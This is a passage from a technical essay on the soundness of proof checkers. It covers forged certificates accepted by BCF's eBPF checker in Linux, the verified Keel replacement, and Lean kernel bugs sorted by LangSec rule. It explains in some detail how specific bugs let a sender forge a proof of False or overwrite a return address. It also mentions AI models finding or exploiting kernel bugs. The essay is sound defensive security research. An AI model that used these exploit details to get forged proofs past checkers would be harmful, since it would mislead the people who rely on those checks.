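Rewrite 73 replaces the comparison *y*·*a* < *x*·*a* with the multiplication-free condition that *y* and *x* differ, *a* is not zero, and *y* < *x* holds exactly when *a* is positive. This is correct for ordinary integers, but signed 8-bit numbers run from −128 to 127, so 64·2 wraps around to −128. With *y* = 64, *x* = 0 and *a* = 2, the comparison becomes −128 < 0, which is true, while the replacement condition is false, so the rule equates true with false.

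Cai and colleagues used this fault to build a 13-step certificate that derives a contradiction without using the kernel's formula. BCF's checker accepted it for every formula, even one that is always true. The certificate acts like a proof of `False` in Lean, except that the kernel then runs the program. The fault also closely resembles the one in Special J, since in both cases people trusted a rule that nobody had proved.

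The shared-term bug best fits Dullien's account of a program entering a weird state before any security property fails. When the checker reordered "*z* < *y*", it changed the only copy in the pool, which silently changed the meaning of every earlier fact that mentioned the term. Those facts could include the kernel's own formula. The checker compared the certificate's formula with the kernel's only once, at the start, so the rest of the certificate could refute a different formula from the kernel's original.

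Four bugs came from missing checks. CONG, the rule that applies an operator to equal operands, took the number of operands from a header supplied by the sender and did not check it. If the header gave three operands and the step provided two, the checker read the third from whatever an earlier step had left in a shared buffer. Heartbleed worked in much the same way, with OpenSSL relying on a false length supplied by the sender. REWRITE did not check that its parameters pointed to the start of a term, so a sender could make it read an operand's position as if it were a header. The checker performed this check for every rule except REWRITE and CONG. A comment on the lookup function said that callers must pass a valid position, but the code on REWRITE's path did not enforce this.

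The other two seem harmless alone. Some rules for formulas also accepted numbers, and DISTINCT_VALUES, which is meant to prove two different constants unequal, also accepted lists of variables. CONG could then derive from *x* = *y* that the lists [*x*] and [*y*] are equal, while DISTINCT_VALUES could derive that they are unequal. Together they could let a sender refute *x* = *y*, even though many values satisfy it.

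The last two bugs are memory errors. ABSORB searches nested terms and records its progress in an array with 64 entries, but it checked the number of entries against 128, the limit for a different search. A deeply nested term made it write past the end of the array, overwriting the function's return address. A standard safeguard in BCF's configuration detects this and halts the machine. Without the safeguard, the sender would choose what the kernel runs next. In the final bug, BITBLAST correctly rejected a bad parameter, but the checker's error-reporting code then crashed while logging it.

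BCF is a set of patches to Linux, so only patched kernels contain this checker. Cai and colleagues loaded forged certificates into a patched kernel, which accepted them.

### How Keel replaces the checker

Keel accepts the same certificate format and fits into the same place in the kernel. Its developers first wrote a checker as an ordinary program in Lean and proved that it accepts a certificate only if no values satisfy the formula. The proof is by induction. There are no conclusions at the start, and for each of the 50 rules, they proved that if all earlier conclusions follow from the formula, the new one does too. So if the last conclusion is a contradiction, no values can satisfy the formula.

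Keel stores its rewrite rules as data, in a table of 164 identities written in a small pattern language, and a single routine applies them all. Each entry needs its own proof, and the overflow in rewrite 73 was exposed when its proof failed. Keel's entry adds the condition that the product must fit. To test how easily others could extend the table, Cai and colleagues added 13 rules that BCF lacked, which took 633 lines of Lean and no change to any C function. Appel wanted each sender to prove such rules from the axioms, whereas Keel's developers prove them once in advance, which keeps the certificates short.

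The Linux kernel can't run Lean programs, so the developers wrote a second version of the checker in EmbC, a fragment of C they defined inside Lean. An EmbC program gets stuck whenever the C standard leaves its behavior undefined, for example when it reads outside an array. The developers proved that Keel never gets stuck, however the kernel responds to its memory requests, and that it frees everything it allocates. They also proved that the C version accepts a certificate only if the Lean version does. A short program then prints the result as 6,616 lines of C.

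BCF's checker allocates each new term separately and may store the same term several times, so it has to compare terms piece by piece. Keel keeps all terms in one flat array and stores each only once, so it can test whether two terms are equal with a single comparison of their positions. Operands always come before the terms that use them in the array, so a term can't contain itself.

Keel also limits how much work a sender can make it do. It starts with two budgets, one for time and one for memory, both proportional to the size of the input. It subtracts from them before every loop, lookup or allocation whose time or memory use depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if a budget runs out. This let the developers prove that time and memory grow at most linearly with the input, without assuming anything about how well the data structures perform. Lean's proof kernel has no comparable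 bound, and could not have one as long as senders can supply their own functions. None of the test certificates exhausted Keel's budgets.

A verified checker might be expected to be slow, but Keel was faster than BCF's.

| Measurement | BCF's checker | Keel |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world program files loaded, of 1,588 | 1,226 | The same 1,226 |
| Stand-alone certificates accepted, of 1,891 | 1,522 | 1,538 |
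| Median time on the slowest 1.4% of certificates in the kernel | 110 µs | 55 µs |
| Peak memory on the median certificate | 10 KB | 13 KB |

Over all certificates in the kernel, Keel was 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker. Users would hardly notice, because the solver and the verifier take up nearly all of a program's loading time. The speed matters more as evidence against the objection that full checking is too slow, especially as Keel checks the 7.2% of steps that BCF's checker skipped.

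The developers also ran both checkers on about 64 million certificates that they had mutated at random, by flipping bytes and by replacing whole terms, steps and references. Keel did not crash, hang or leak memory on any of them. These runs tested what Keel's proof assumes rather than establishes, such as the correctness of the translation to C. The developers also compared the two checkers' results. Since Keel's rules are proved sound, any step that only BCF's checker accepted pointed to either a bug in that checker or a valid step that Keel does not support. Two of the 13 bugs, the reordering of bit strings and the crash in the log, showed up only in this testing. A third, the shared-term bug, was found by checking BCF's code against Keel's specification.

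### What Keel still trusts

The proofs that connect the C code to the Lean checker and bound its resource use run to about 65,000 lines, fourteen times the length of the EmbC program. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped write both the proofs and the checker. Cai and colleagues do not rely on either tool for correctness, because Lean checks every proof. Users of Keel therefore have to trust Lean's own proof kernel, though it is missing from the paper's list of trusted components. The risk is smaller than for a service that accepts proofs from strangers, and running the proofs through an independent checker would reduce it further.

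Their list contains the definitions of bit-vector arithmetic and EmbC, the description of how the kernel's functions behave, the program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. They checked EmbC against CompCert's definition of C, which makes a mistake in EmbC's definition less likely.

The list also includes the eBPF verifier, which builds the formula. Keel guarantees only that the formula it receives is unsatisfiable. If the verifier leaves out an instruction that matters, a valid certificate will refute the wrong formula and Linux will run an unsafe program. Linux developers already use a tool called Agni to prove that the verifier's range analysis is sound, but translating a program's path into a formula is a separate task that Keel's proofs do not cover.

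## Checkers designed around a small input language

Keel combines a simple certificate format with a proof that its checker is correct. Many checkers have only one of these safeguards. A simple format gives the checker less to do, but developers can still implement it incorrectly, as they did in BCF. A correctness proof can cover a checker with complicated input, but it establishes only the properties in its specification.

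### Metamath Zero

Mario Carneiro designed Metamath Zero, a successor to Metamath, around a very small checker. The checker takes a readable text file containing the axioms, definitions and theorem statements, and a binary file containing the proofs. It accepts the pair only if the binary file proves every theorem stated in the text file, so a reader can learn what the sender has proved from the text file alone.

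The proofs are instructions for a simple stack machine. One instruction builds a term, another applies an earlier theorem to the terms on top of the stack, and another saves a result so later steps can refer to it by number. The checker reads the instructions once, in order. Like Keel, it keeps a single copy of each term, which makes comparisons fast.

Metamath Zero differs most clearly from Lean in how it handles definitions. Suppose a library defines 2 as the successor of 1, and a proof needs to turn a fact about the successor of 1 into a fact about 2. Lean's kernel determines without guidance from the proof that the two are the same. In Metamath Zero, the proof must contain a conversion step that specifies which definition to unfold and where. The checker only has to confirm that step, so it avoids the search that makes definitional equality so slow to decide.

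The checker verifies set.mm, Metamath's main library, in under 200 milliseconds. In Breitner's Lean Kernel Arena, the official Lean kernel needs 33.7 minutes for Mathlib. Mathlib is much larger and covers different mathematics, so the formats explain only part of this gap. Metamath Zero is also fast because another program has already found every proof step. Where Lean's kernel would run a calculation, some tool has to write it out in full as proof steps, which the sender has to store and transmit.

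### Hints in SAT certificates

LRAT, a certificate format for SAT solvers, also removes the search from checking. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, gives an example with three variables and six numbered conditions, which specialists call clauses. These are the first three:

1. *x*₁ or *x*₂ or *x*₃
2. *x*₁ or *x*₂ or not *x*₃
3. *x*₁ or not *x*₂

The certificate begins by adding two more:

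```
7 1 2 0 1 2 0
8 1 0 7 3 0
```

The first line adds clause 7, "*x*₁ or *x*₂". The zero after it ends the clause, and the remaining numbers are hints to use clauses 1 and 2. To check the line, the checker assumes that *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both false. Clause 1 then forces *x*₃ to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so the assumption was wrong. The second line adds "*x*₁" with clauses 7 and 3 as hints. If *x*₁ is false, clause 7 forces *x*₂ to be true, which makes clause 3 false. The full certificate continues until it reaches the empty clause, which is a contradiction.

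An older format, DRAT, has no hints. Its checker has to search all the clauses, of which there may be millions, to find the ones each step needs. LRAT lists those clauses on every line, which removes the search but makes the files larger. Some solvers, such as CaDiCaL, write LRAT directly. If a solver produces only DRAT, a separate program has to add the hints afterwards from a stored file.

Certificates can be enormous even without hints, which makes them hard for a skeptical reader to obtain and check. The DRAT proof for one problem about Pythagorean triples took up almost 200 terabytes. Szeider found in August 2026 that the project's page was still online but its link to a 68-gigabyte archive of supporting files was dead.

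### Streaming certificates into Lean

Szeider's tool, lrat-catcher, checks a certificate while the solver is still producing it. The solver sends its output through a pipe, and Lean checks each block in memory, then discards it. To make this possible, Szeider divided the check into parts, each starting from the state the previous one left, and proved that a chain of successful parts refutes the original formula. The tool also removes deleted clauses from its state, so the memory it needs depends on the number of clauses still in use. It checked a certificate of around 500 gigabytes using less than 4 gigabytes of memory.

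In the largest test, the tool imported 174 terabytes of certificates for the empty-hexagon problem without storing any of them. The problem asks how many points in the plane are needed to guarantee that some six of them form a convex hexagon with no other point inside.

LangSec's Recognizer pattern would not allow this, because the program acts on the beginning of the input before it has seen the end. Szeider relies on a proof instead. The soundness theorem covers every possible stream of bytes, so a corrupted or malicious certificate can make the check fail but cannot produce a false theorem. Szeider therefore classes the solver and its output as "adversarial" and the code that reads the pipe as trusted. The formula parser needs more care than the certificate parser, because an error in parsing the formula would produce a true theorem about the wrong formula. In the case studies, which include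 the Ramsey number R(4,4) = 18, Szeider avoids this risk by writing the translation from mathematics to formula in Lean and proving it correct.

The tool is slow compared with specialized checkers. On a 276-megabyte certificate, it used about 15 times the processor time of lrat_isa, the fastest verified checker in the comparison. But it gives the user a named Lean theorem that other proofs can use.

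However, that theorem depends on more than Lean's kernel. The tool uses `native_decide`, which adds an axiom for each run. A second kernel can't repeat the calculation because the certificate no longer exists, so someone who doubts the result has to run the solver again. Mathlib has a command that turns each certificate step into part of an ordinary proof term and needs no extra axiom, but the term grows with the certificate and eventually exhausts memory.

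### What a verified checker proves

In October 2026, de Moura announced that Lean now ships with verified kernels. How much a user gains from such a kernel depends on the specification it was verified against, the parts of the program the proof covers, and the proof's assumptions. Earlier projects differ widely on all three.

Candle is a verified version of HOL Light. HOL Light has ten primitive rules, and slides from the ITP School (2023) show that it defines even "true" and "and" in terms of equality. Candle's developers proved that every theorem it produces follows from the rules of higher-order logic. They wrote Candle in CakeML, a dialect of the programming language ML with a verified compiler, so the proof extends to the machine code. The proof still assumes that the model of the processor is accurate, that the operating system behaves as described, and that HOL4, the proof assistant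 they used, is sound.

Candle has a small logic, but its users write ML programs as input. The language's type system ensures that only the kernel's functions can create an object of type "theorem", and the developers had to prove that no program can forge one. Candle therefore shows that a checker can be safe even when its input is not simple. Its input language is far too powerful by LangSec's standards, but under the proof's assumptions, a sender cannot make Candle accept a false theorem, although they can waste computing time.

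The MetaRocq project worked with a much larger logic. Its members described most of Rocq's type theory in Rocq and wrote a type checker that they proved sound and complete, meaning it accepts exactly the terms their description allows. In the process, they found that Rocq's official checker rejected some terms it should have accepted, a bug the Rocq developers fixed in version 8.14. The MetaRocq team also verified a program that strips types and proofs from a definition to leave runnable code.

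MetaRocq's checker leaves out some features, including the module system, and its proof assumes that computation on well-typed terms always ends. The team had to assume this because it would imply that Rocq is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Rocq cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. They also assumed a suitable test for whether recursive functions terminate. Stérin and Brossard's two Rocq bugs were in the official version of that test, so MetaRocq's proof would not have exposed them.

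### Lean4Lean

Lean4Lean, Carneiro's checker, is the comparable project for Lean. Its code derives from the official kernel, so a flaw found while proving Lean4Lean correct often exists in the kernel too.

Carneiro has proved that the main type-checking functions are correct for a fixed environment. If the equality test returns true for two well-typed terms, they are equal under Lean's rules, and if the type inference function returns a type for a term, the term has that type. The proof does not yet cover inductive types, projections, or the function that adds a declaration to the environment. Carneiro considers the last gap the most significant, because nobody can use a kernel without that function.

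Part of the theory is also unproved. Carneiro had published a proof that all types of a given term are definitionally equal, but later found an error in it, so the claim is now a conjecture. He still believes it and needs some form of it to finish verifying the checker. The consistency of Lean's logic does not depend on the conjecture, since there are other arguments for consistency. But according to the abstract of a January 2026 POPL talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, nobody had formalized the argument for soundness.

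The unfinished proof has already exposed a soundness bug. Lean stores a 64-bit number with each expression, and part of it records which variables the expression contains. When this part overflowed, Lean printed an error but continued with the value 0, meaning no variables. Universe levels had the same flaw. Carneiro's example wraps a universe variable *u* in 2^24 copies of "the maximum of 0 and", which leaves the value unchanged but makes the expression deep enough to overflow. Lean then treated the expression as independent of *u*, which let a sender derive that universes 0 and 1 are equal. Carneiro found the bug while investigating why he could not prove a theorem about the function involved.

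Lean's developers made the overflow stop the program instead. Carneiro considers this fix incomplete, because the function's visible definition still doesn't match the behavior his proof has to assume. The proof therefore relies on an assumption that is false, but only in a case that no running program can reach.

Finishing the proof of the equality test would not have prevented the bug in Lean's equality cache. The cache's "equal" answers were correct under Lean's rules, which is all that Carneiro's specification requires, but they were inconsistent. The code that needed consistent answers handles inductive types, where Lean4Lean has no proof yet. The bug with phantom parameters was also in the handling of inductive types.

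### Checking inductive types through a translation

A checker called lean-inductive-models rewrites each inductive type in a simpler form and checks the result, so it does not have to rely on the complicated construction in the official kernel.

The idea has a long history among Lean users. In *kernel extension*, Breitner (2024) suggested moving the handling of nested types out of the kernel, and Carneiro showed how to encode a tree whose nodes hold lists of trees. The first step, which the kernel already takes, replaces "list of trees" with a new type, `ListTree`. The second step merges `Tree` and `ListTree` into one family of types, `TreeGen`, with a label that is either `Tree` or `ListTree`. A `Tree` is then a `TreeGen` with the label `Tree`. The kernel needs to support only `TreeGen`, whose rules are much simpler than those for nesting.

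The difficult part is getting back to the type the user wrote. Breitner proposed that the kernel accept definitions in place of the original type, its constructors and its recursor if their types match and every computation rule still holds. With this test, a mistake in the translation would cause a rejection instead of a false theorem. Carneiro also wanted nested types out of the kernel, but warned that adding new equalities afterwards could make some computations run forever.

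The participants were right about where the danger lay. Breitner thought a soundness bug was most likely in the code for mutually dependent types. Arthur Adjedj pointed out that the kernel never type-checked the recursors it generated and recommended that it should. When Breitner asked whether this would guard only against programming errors, Adjedj said it would. Two years later, OpenAI's models exploited such an error, and the developers added the check. Adjedj was too optimistic about the translation of nested types, which he argued needed little trust because all the important checks came after it. The Collatz bug worked because the translation deleted the faulty part before those checks.

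The approach is well suited to catching errors like the mismatched recursor in the two cache exploits, which lean-inductive-models caught, according to Lean's release notes. No correct definition in the simpler form could have both that recursor's type and its faulty computation rule. The Arena entry `ind-models` is apparently the same program. These are its results from late November 2026, alongside those of the official kernel and Lean4Lean.

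| Checker | Invalid proofs accepted, of 97 | Valid proofs rejected, of 150 | Processor time for Mathlib | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel 4.35.0 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB |
| `ind-models` | 0 | 0 | 36.0 min | 6.0 GB |
| Lean4Lean | 0 | 7 | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB |

A different treatment of the most error-prone part of the kernel is well worth a 7% increase in checking time. But the program took 60% longer than the official kernel on another large library, and 129 times as long on a small test with many projections. The Lean Kernel Arena's page for Lean4Lean lists seven wrongly rejected proofs. Five of them are performance tests that the program stopped checking in under a second, which suggests that it reached its limit on nested calls.

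### What belongs in a kernel?

Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of Isabelle, used the Collatz "disproof" to question the practice of building recursive functions and inductive types into a proof checker's kernel. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic, he acknowledged that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. But Isabelle and HOL Light don't build these features into their kernels.

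HOL Light derives inductive definitions instead of building them into its kernel. To define the even numbers, it starts with two rules, that 0 is even and that *n* + 2 is even whenever *n* is. It then defines "even" to mean "belongs to every set that obeys both rules". From this definition it proves that the rules hold and that induction over even numbers works. The note *Inductive Definitions* puts the code that automates this at about 380 lines, none of which has to be trusted, because a mistake would produce a proof that the kernel rejects. A commenter on Hacker News put the kernel at about 500 lines.

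The approach demands a lot of work from developers. Paulson calls deriving recursion from basic logic "surprisingly difficult" on his University of Cambridge page, *Papers on (Co)Induction and (Co)Recursion*. Lean 3 tried something similar for nested types, but Carneiro called its version buggy and incomplete, and Adjedj found a definition that seemed to make it loop forever. In a 2021 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Carneiro advised users to avoid nested types in Lean 3. Lean 4 moved nested types into the kernel.

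Another defense of Lean's design is that it requires no additional trust. A user asked in 2022 why the kernel didn't just provide a few basic types from which people could build the rest. Chris B replied in the Zulip Chat Archive that anyone who trusts the kernel's general rules to handle those basic types already trusts the theory behind all the others. This is true of the theory but not of the code, since defining the natural numbers doesn't run the part of the kernel that translates nested types.

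Lean's history supports Paulson. According to Carneiro, nobody ever reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. Lean 4's kernel added fast arithmetic, nested types and built-in projections, and soundness bugs came with them. The comparison is not quite fair, because the AI models of 2026 never searched Lean 3 for bugs.

The strongest argument for a large kernel concerns computation. In a passage quoted by Hacker News commenters, Paulson observes that only systems with stored proof objects seem to need everything in the kernel. One commenter explained that this keeps the stored proof from becoming absurdly large. HOL Light can carry out a calculation as millions of small kernel steps and discard each one as it goes. In Lean, the stored proof term would have to contain all of those steps, so Lean has the kernel repeat the calculation instead. HOL Light's default saves space but leaves no proof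 for a second checker to read, so a user who wants independent checking has to record every step.

Built-in computation also makes Lean's types more convenient. The Lean Language Reference's *Inductive Types* states that new inductive types "extend Lean's core logic" and are not encoded as other data. A list of length 1 + 1 has the same type as a list of length 2 because the kernel can compute the sum. Otherwise, users would have to supply a proof each time they treated one as the other. Some users also want to run the programs inside their proofs, although another commenter doubted that anyone really does this and pointed out that Isabelle can export programs without proof objects.

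These reasons apply unequally to the two things in dispute. The results for `ind-models` suggest that a checker can avoid trusting the complicated rules for inductive types with little loss on ordinary mathematics. But such a checker still evaluates functions, and nobody has shown how to avoid that with similarly little loss. The same commenter proposed starting with a simple logic and adding features only with a proof that they are sound. Candle's developers did this for computation by adding a fast evaluator to its kernel and extending the soundness proof to cover it, which made some calculations faster by several orders of magnitude.

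## Which known bugs the rules would have prevented

Nobody seems to have published a complete argument for applying LangSec's rules to proof checkers. Böving's reasons for building Comparator come closest, though he doesn't mention LangSec. Such an argument needs four premises:

1. A proof checker is a recognizer, and some of its input is hostile.
2. Its soundness bugs arise where its code uses more of the input than it has recognized.
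3. LangSec's rules remove bugs of that kind.
4. Developers and users can bear the cost.

### Is a proof checker a recognizer?

Some of the input is clearly hostile, or might as well be, as Kumar's Collatz file and the DeepSeek model's proofs showed. A checker is also a recognizer, though this is less obvious. When Hanson posted his negative natural number, SafeVerify's developer asked how anyone could tell a well-formed object from a malformed one. He suggested that the official definition might be whatever stayed valid after a round trip through the exporter. Böving thought the question was easy to answer, because an object is well formed if it can be built from the constructors of safe Lean. That defines a precise language, which Comparator's parser recognizes. The kernel has to recognize a second language, the valid proofs, which is much harder.

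Lean's kernel is mostly a recognizer, which only accepts or rejects its input, but it also generates recursors. According to the Lean Language Reference, the kernel used to install these with a function that does not recheck them. The exploits against the equality cache relied on this, because the faulty object was one the kernel had generated itself. LangSec's rules cover what a program reads, so they help here only if developers treat the kernel's own output as new input. The check added in August 2026 does roughly that.

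### The bugs, sorted by rule

The tables below sort 33 bugs by the rule that would have stopped them. An *inert format* lets the sender transmit only a description of terms, without code or memory addresses. *Full recognition first* means that the checker examines every part of the input before using it and rejects whatever it cannot classify. A *weaker language* omits a feature, or makes the sender write out steps that the checker would otherwise compute. *Agreement of readers* means that all code that reads the same input must interpret it the same way.

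This classification is inferred from published bug descriptions, and no source sorts the bugs this way. A question mark means the classification is doubtful. The tables omit faults in surrounding tools, such as the one in `apply?`. They also omit the array overflow that fuzzing exposed in lean-zip, which has not produced a false theorem.

| Bug in Lean, nanoda or Rocq | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
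| Lean: temporary variable in an opaque declaration | Inert format | The text format apparently cannot express one |
| Lean: natural number below zero | Inert format | The number lost its minus sign in the text, and the proof failed |
| Lean: fault in the module system | Inert format | Comparator's users were safe |
| Lean: type named like one of the kernel's own copies | Full recognition first | A check on names stops it |
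| Lean: wrong number of universe parameters | Full recognition first | Counting them stops it |
| Lean: overflow in very deep expressions | Full recognition first? | A depth limit stops the known example, but computation might build deeper terms |
| Lean: unchecked phantom parameter | Full recognition first? | Recognizing the argument takes the whole type checker |
| Lean: "unable to tell" treated as "not a proposition" | Full recognition first? | The kernel has to compute before it can tell |
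| Lean: second spelling of `Prop` | Weaker language? | Allowing one spelling stops the known file, but substitution might produce others |
| Lean: order-dependent equality cache | Weaker language? | Written-out equality steps would make the search unnecessary |
| Lean: errors in old versions of GMP | Weaker language? | Smaller numerals avoid rarely used code |
| Lean: compiled string function differs from its definition | Agreement of readers? | The rule supplies no practical test for compiled code |
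| Lean: compiled 64-bit subtraction differs from the kernel's | Agreement of readers? | As above |
| Lean: overflowing reference count | None | The fault was in memory management |
| nanoda: structure name in a projection not checked | Full recognition first? | The check requires type inference |
| nanoda: recursor rules compared with themselves | Weaker language | The format could omit the redundant rules |
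| nanoda: "plus one" ignored when comparing universes | None | The comparison was wrong |
| Rocq: value changed between two helper functions | Weaker language | Without recursive functions, the kernel needs no termination check |
| Rocq: call hidden inside a second recursive function | Weaker language | As above |

The other 14 bugs come from proof-carrying code. One is the false axiom in the Java compiler Special J, and the rest are the 13 that Cai and colleagues found in BCF's checker for the Linux kernel.

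| Bug in proof-carrying code | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Special J: one object's method called on another | None | The trusted axiom was false |
| BCF: some steps accepted unchecked | Full recognition first? | A parser could reject the reserved table entry, but not a wrong sum |
| BCF: rules for formulas accept numbers | Full recognition first | A simple type check stops it |
| BCF: rule for distinct constants accepts lists | Full recognition first | As above |
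| BCF: sender's operand count trusted | Full recognition first | Comparing two counts stops it |
| BCF: parameter points into the middle of a term | Full recognition first | A position check stops it |
| BCF: crash while logging a rejected parameter | Full recognition first? | The check worked, but the logging code mishandled the rejection |
| BCF: exclusive-or rules ignore later operands | Weaker language? | The format could allow only two operands |
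| BCF: comparison of products ignores overflow | None | The rule was false |
| BCF: joined constants computed in 32 bits | None | The arithmetic was wrong |
| BCF: joined bit strings reordered | None | The rule was false |
| BCF: reordering changes a shared term | None | The checker altered a term it had already read |
| BCF: long shifts computed wrongly | None | The arithmetic was wrong |
| BCF: write past the end of an array | None | A check existed but used the wrong limit |

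By this count, the rules would clearly have prevented 12 of the 33 bugs and might have prevented another 12, but would not have prevented the other nine. Momot and colleagues judged that their rules would have prevented 35 of 47 bugs in OpenSSL, or 74%. The figure here is 73% if the uncertain cases are included and 36% if they are not. All three percentages rely on hindsight, which makes it easy to find some rule that fits.

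Security specialists have disagreed about the phantom-parameter bug too. Brossard filed it under both type confusion and improper input validation. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, which also credits Brossard, lists only type confusion and rates the severity slightly lower, at 6.8. The bug would also fit under agreement of readers, since the kernel checked one version of the declaration and stored another. Someone who shares Paulson's view of kernels could put it under weaker language, because a kernel without nested types has no phantom parameters.

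The premise about where soundness bugs arise fits fewer bugs than the rules as a whole would have prevented. It fits the 12 bugs under full recognition and the three under inert format, less than half of the total even counting every doubtful case. Many of the others occurred in code that recognized its input correctly but then reasoned about it incorrectly.

The rules would have prevented 17 of the 19 bugs in Lean, nanoda and Rocq, but only seven of the 14 in proof-carrying code. BCF's format was already flat and inert, and the sender couldn't define functions, so there was less for LangSec to improve. The remaining bugs were mostly mistakes in logic and arithmetic.

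### A fairer test in the Lean 4.33.0 notes

The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 offer a test that depends less on hindsight. Lean's developers labeled each kernel fix to tell users whether it affected them, and they weren't trying to evaluate LangSec. The Lean Language Reference describes five of the fixes as definite soundness problems. (A sixth was only a possible one.)

| Fix | Problem | Affected Comparator's users? |
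|---|---|---|
| #14498 | Temporary variables in opaque declarations | No |
| #14609 | Fault in the module system | No |
| #14616 | Names reserved for nested types | No |
| #14577 | Unchecked phantom parameters | Yes |
| #14613 | Second spelling of `Prop` | Yes |

Comparator therefore protected its users from three of the five. The inert format may not account for all three, because a text file can contain a reserved name and the notes don't explain why Comparator was unaffected.

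The sample also depends on how people searched for bugs. In his August postmortem, de Moura attributes three of the five fixes to one search, in which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to help Lean's developers. Nanoda, a second checker, caught every bug from that search, including the second spelling of `Prop`, which the text format did not block.

The next release weakened the case for the inert format. Lean's September notes describe the equality cache bug and the `is_prop` fault, and the Arena distributes exploits for both as exported text. With these two included, the count is three of seven. We would expect this if researchers keep looking for bugs that still work after the easy routes are closed.

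### What the rules cost

Using an inert format is now practical enough to be routine. Since version 4.35.0, a Lean user can run `lake check`, which exports a project as text and rechecks it in a sandbox. According to de Moura, a stricter mode adds four other kernels and a version of the official one with a hardened memory allocator. If memory is corrupted, the allocator stops the program, which might otherwise give a wrong answer. This addresses faults like the overflowing reference count, which none of LangSec's rules covers.

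Axiom Math's measurements showed that full checking still takes much longer than a quick look at the environment. But resource limits and extra checks need not add much time. When Cai and colleagues removed the time and memory counters from Keel, the ten largest certificates took only 2% less time to check.

An inert format is useful only if the system stores a complete proof to send. On his blog, Machine Logic, Paulson argues that storing proofs has been unnecessary for half a century. Robin Milner designed the programming language ML so that only the kernel's functions could create a theorem, which protects the kernel from the rest of the program without storing any proofs. Paulson compares stored proofs to "pulling a spare car on a trailer" in case the first one breaks down. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had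 missed.

Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the bugs from Selsam's search. But friendly researchers were looking for those bugs, so Paulson may still be right about proofs that people submitted in earnest. His alternative also depends on running the sender's proof inside a trusted ML program. That suits someone checking their own work better than a service that receives files from strangers.

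Requiring a weaker language would harm Lean more than any of the other rules. Dropping the redundant recursor rules from the export format would have almost no downside. Making senders write out every equality step would remove a class of faults, but it would also take away the computation that many Lean proofs rely on. The premise that the rules have little downside therefore holds for an inert format and for simple early checks, but not for the most ambitious version of LangSec.

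### Is full recognition just proof checking?

Recognizing a valid network packet is usually much easier than acting on it, but in a logic as rich as Lean's, recognizing valid input can be the harder task. To check that the argument for a phantom parameter is well typed, the kernel may need all of its machinery, including the evaluation of functions that the sender wrote. To follow the rule of recognizing the whole input first, developers would then have to write a correct proof checker, which they were already trying to do.

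This objection holds for most of the doubtful judgments in the tables, but not for the simple checks. A parser can count parameters, reject reserved names and confirm that a position is the start of a term without understanding the proof. Such checks alone would have prevented six of the bugs, four of them in BCF.

Even where recognition requires the type checker, developers can still use the rule to search for places where part of a declaration disappears before anything has examined it, as happened with phantom parameters. They can also look for tests that return "no" when they can't determine the answer, as `is_prop` did. Lean's developers have tightened checks even where they knew of no bug. Two of the hardening changes in version 4.33.0 make the kernel check the types of local declarations sooner and check more of its invariants explicitly. The rule therefore helps developers review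 code, but it doesn't add a separate layer of protection.

### A strict reader can apply a false rule

BCF's checker could have parsed every certificate correctly and still accepted a false conclusion. A stricter parser would not have stopped the forgery that Cai and colleagues built on the rule about products, because the file was well formed. It would not have stopped Special J's harmful axiom either, for the same reason.

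There is good evidence that Lean's official rules are not the problem. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Carneiro established that Lean's type theory is consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent when extended with infinitely many very large sets called inaccessible cardinals. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that the two systems also prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so if Lean's rules allowed a disproof of it, the extended set theory would too. De Moura likewise described the phantom-parameter bug as a fault in the implementation, not the theory.

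Certificate formats rarely have such a theory behind them. Their designers collect rules that are useful to solvers, and a single false rule lets a solver refute anything. A small, regular format makes a false rule easier to find, though LangSec cannot identify which rule is false. The median rewrite rule that Cai and colleagues added to Keel's table took 35 lines of Lean, including its proof. If each rule had been separate C code, its proof would also have had to deal with pointers and memory.

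### Would proof or fuzzing achieve more?

The strongest alternative to LangSec is a proof that the checker is correct. De Moura writes that completing the verification of Carneiro's Lean4Lean would have exposed the phantom-parameter bug. Another checker, con-leche, already has a consistency proof. Anthropic's Claude models wrote con-leche in Lean and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. Every environment that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of `False` unless that set theory is inconsistent. The theorem rules out mistakes in the kernel's logic, including those that no LangSec rule covers. De Moura reports that con-leche executes 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel on Mathlib, so the proof has not made it slow.

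Until recently, one argument for LangSec was that it took far less work than formal verification. In a personal account of his career in both fields, Donaldson (2026) notes that the verified operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof. Re-verifying the kernel after a later addition to the code took around a person-year. He thinks AI models have changed this since late 2025, and con-leche supports his view.

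A proof about a checker still needs assumptions about the input. The theorem about con-leche covers only ordinary Lean values, so it doesn't apply if a forged file puts a negative natural number into the program's memory. It does apply if the program instead reads inert text and builds new objects from it. This is the best defense of LangSec, and it gives the rules a smaller but necessary role.

The theorem also doesn't cover the compiler and runtime. To reduce the risk from bugs in them, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A user who runs both versions is exposed only to a fault that affects two unrelated compilers and runtimes in the same way.

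Ideally, a checker would also accept only statements that can be derived in Lean's logic. Consistency is slightly weaker than this. The theorem as described doesn't rule out the checker accepting a statement that is true in the model but has no derivation, though few mathematicians would worry about that.

Fuzzing requires no theory of the checker. Donaldson, who moved from formal verification to fuzzing around 2014, was persuaded by the real bugs it finds in very large programs. It also finds bugs in verification tools. Researchers found 50 bugs in Frama-C, which analyzes C programs, by feeding it randomly generated code. Donaldson's group found soundness bugs in commercial tools that check whether two hardware designs are equivalent. Only fuzzing revealed two of the 13 bugs in BCF's checker.

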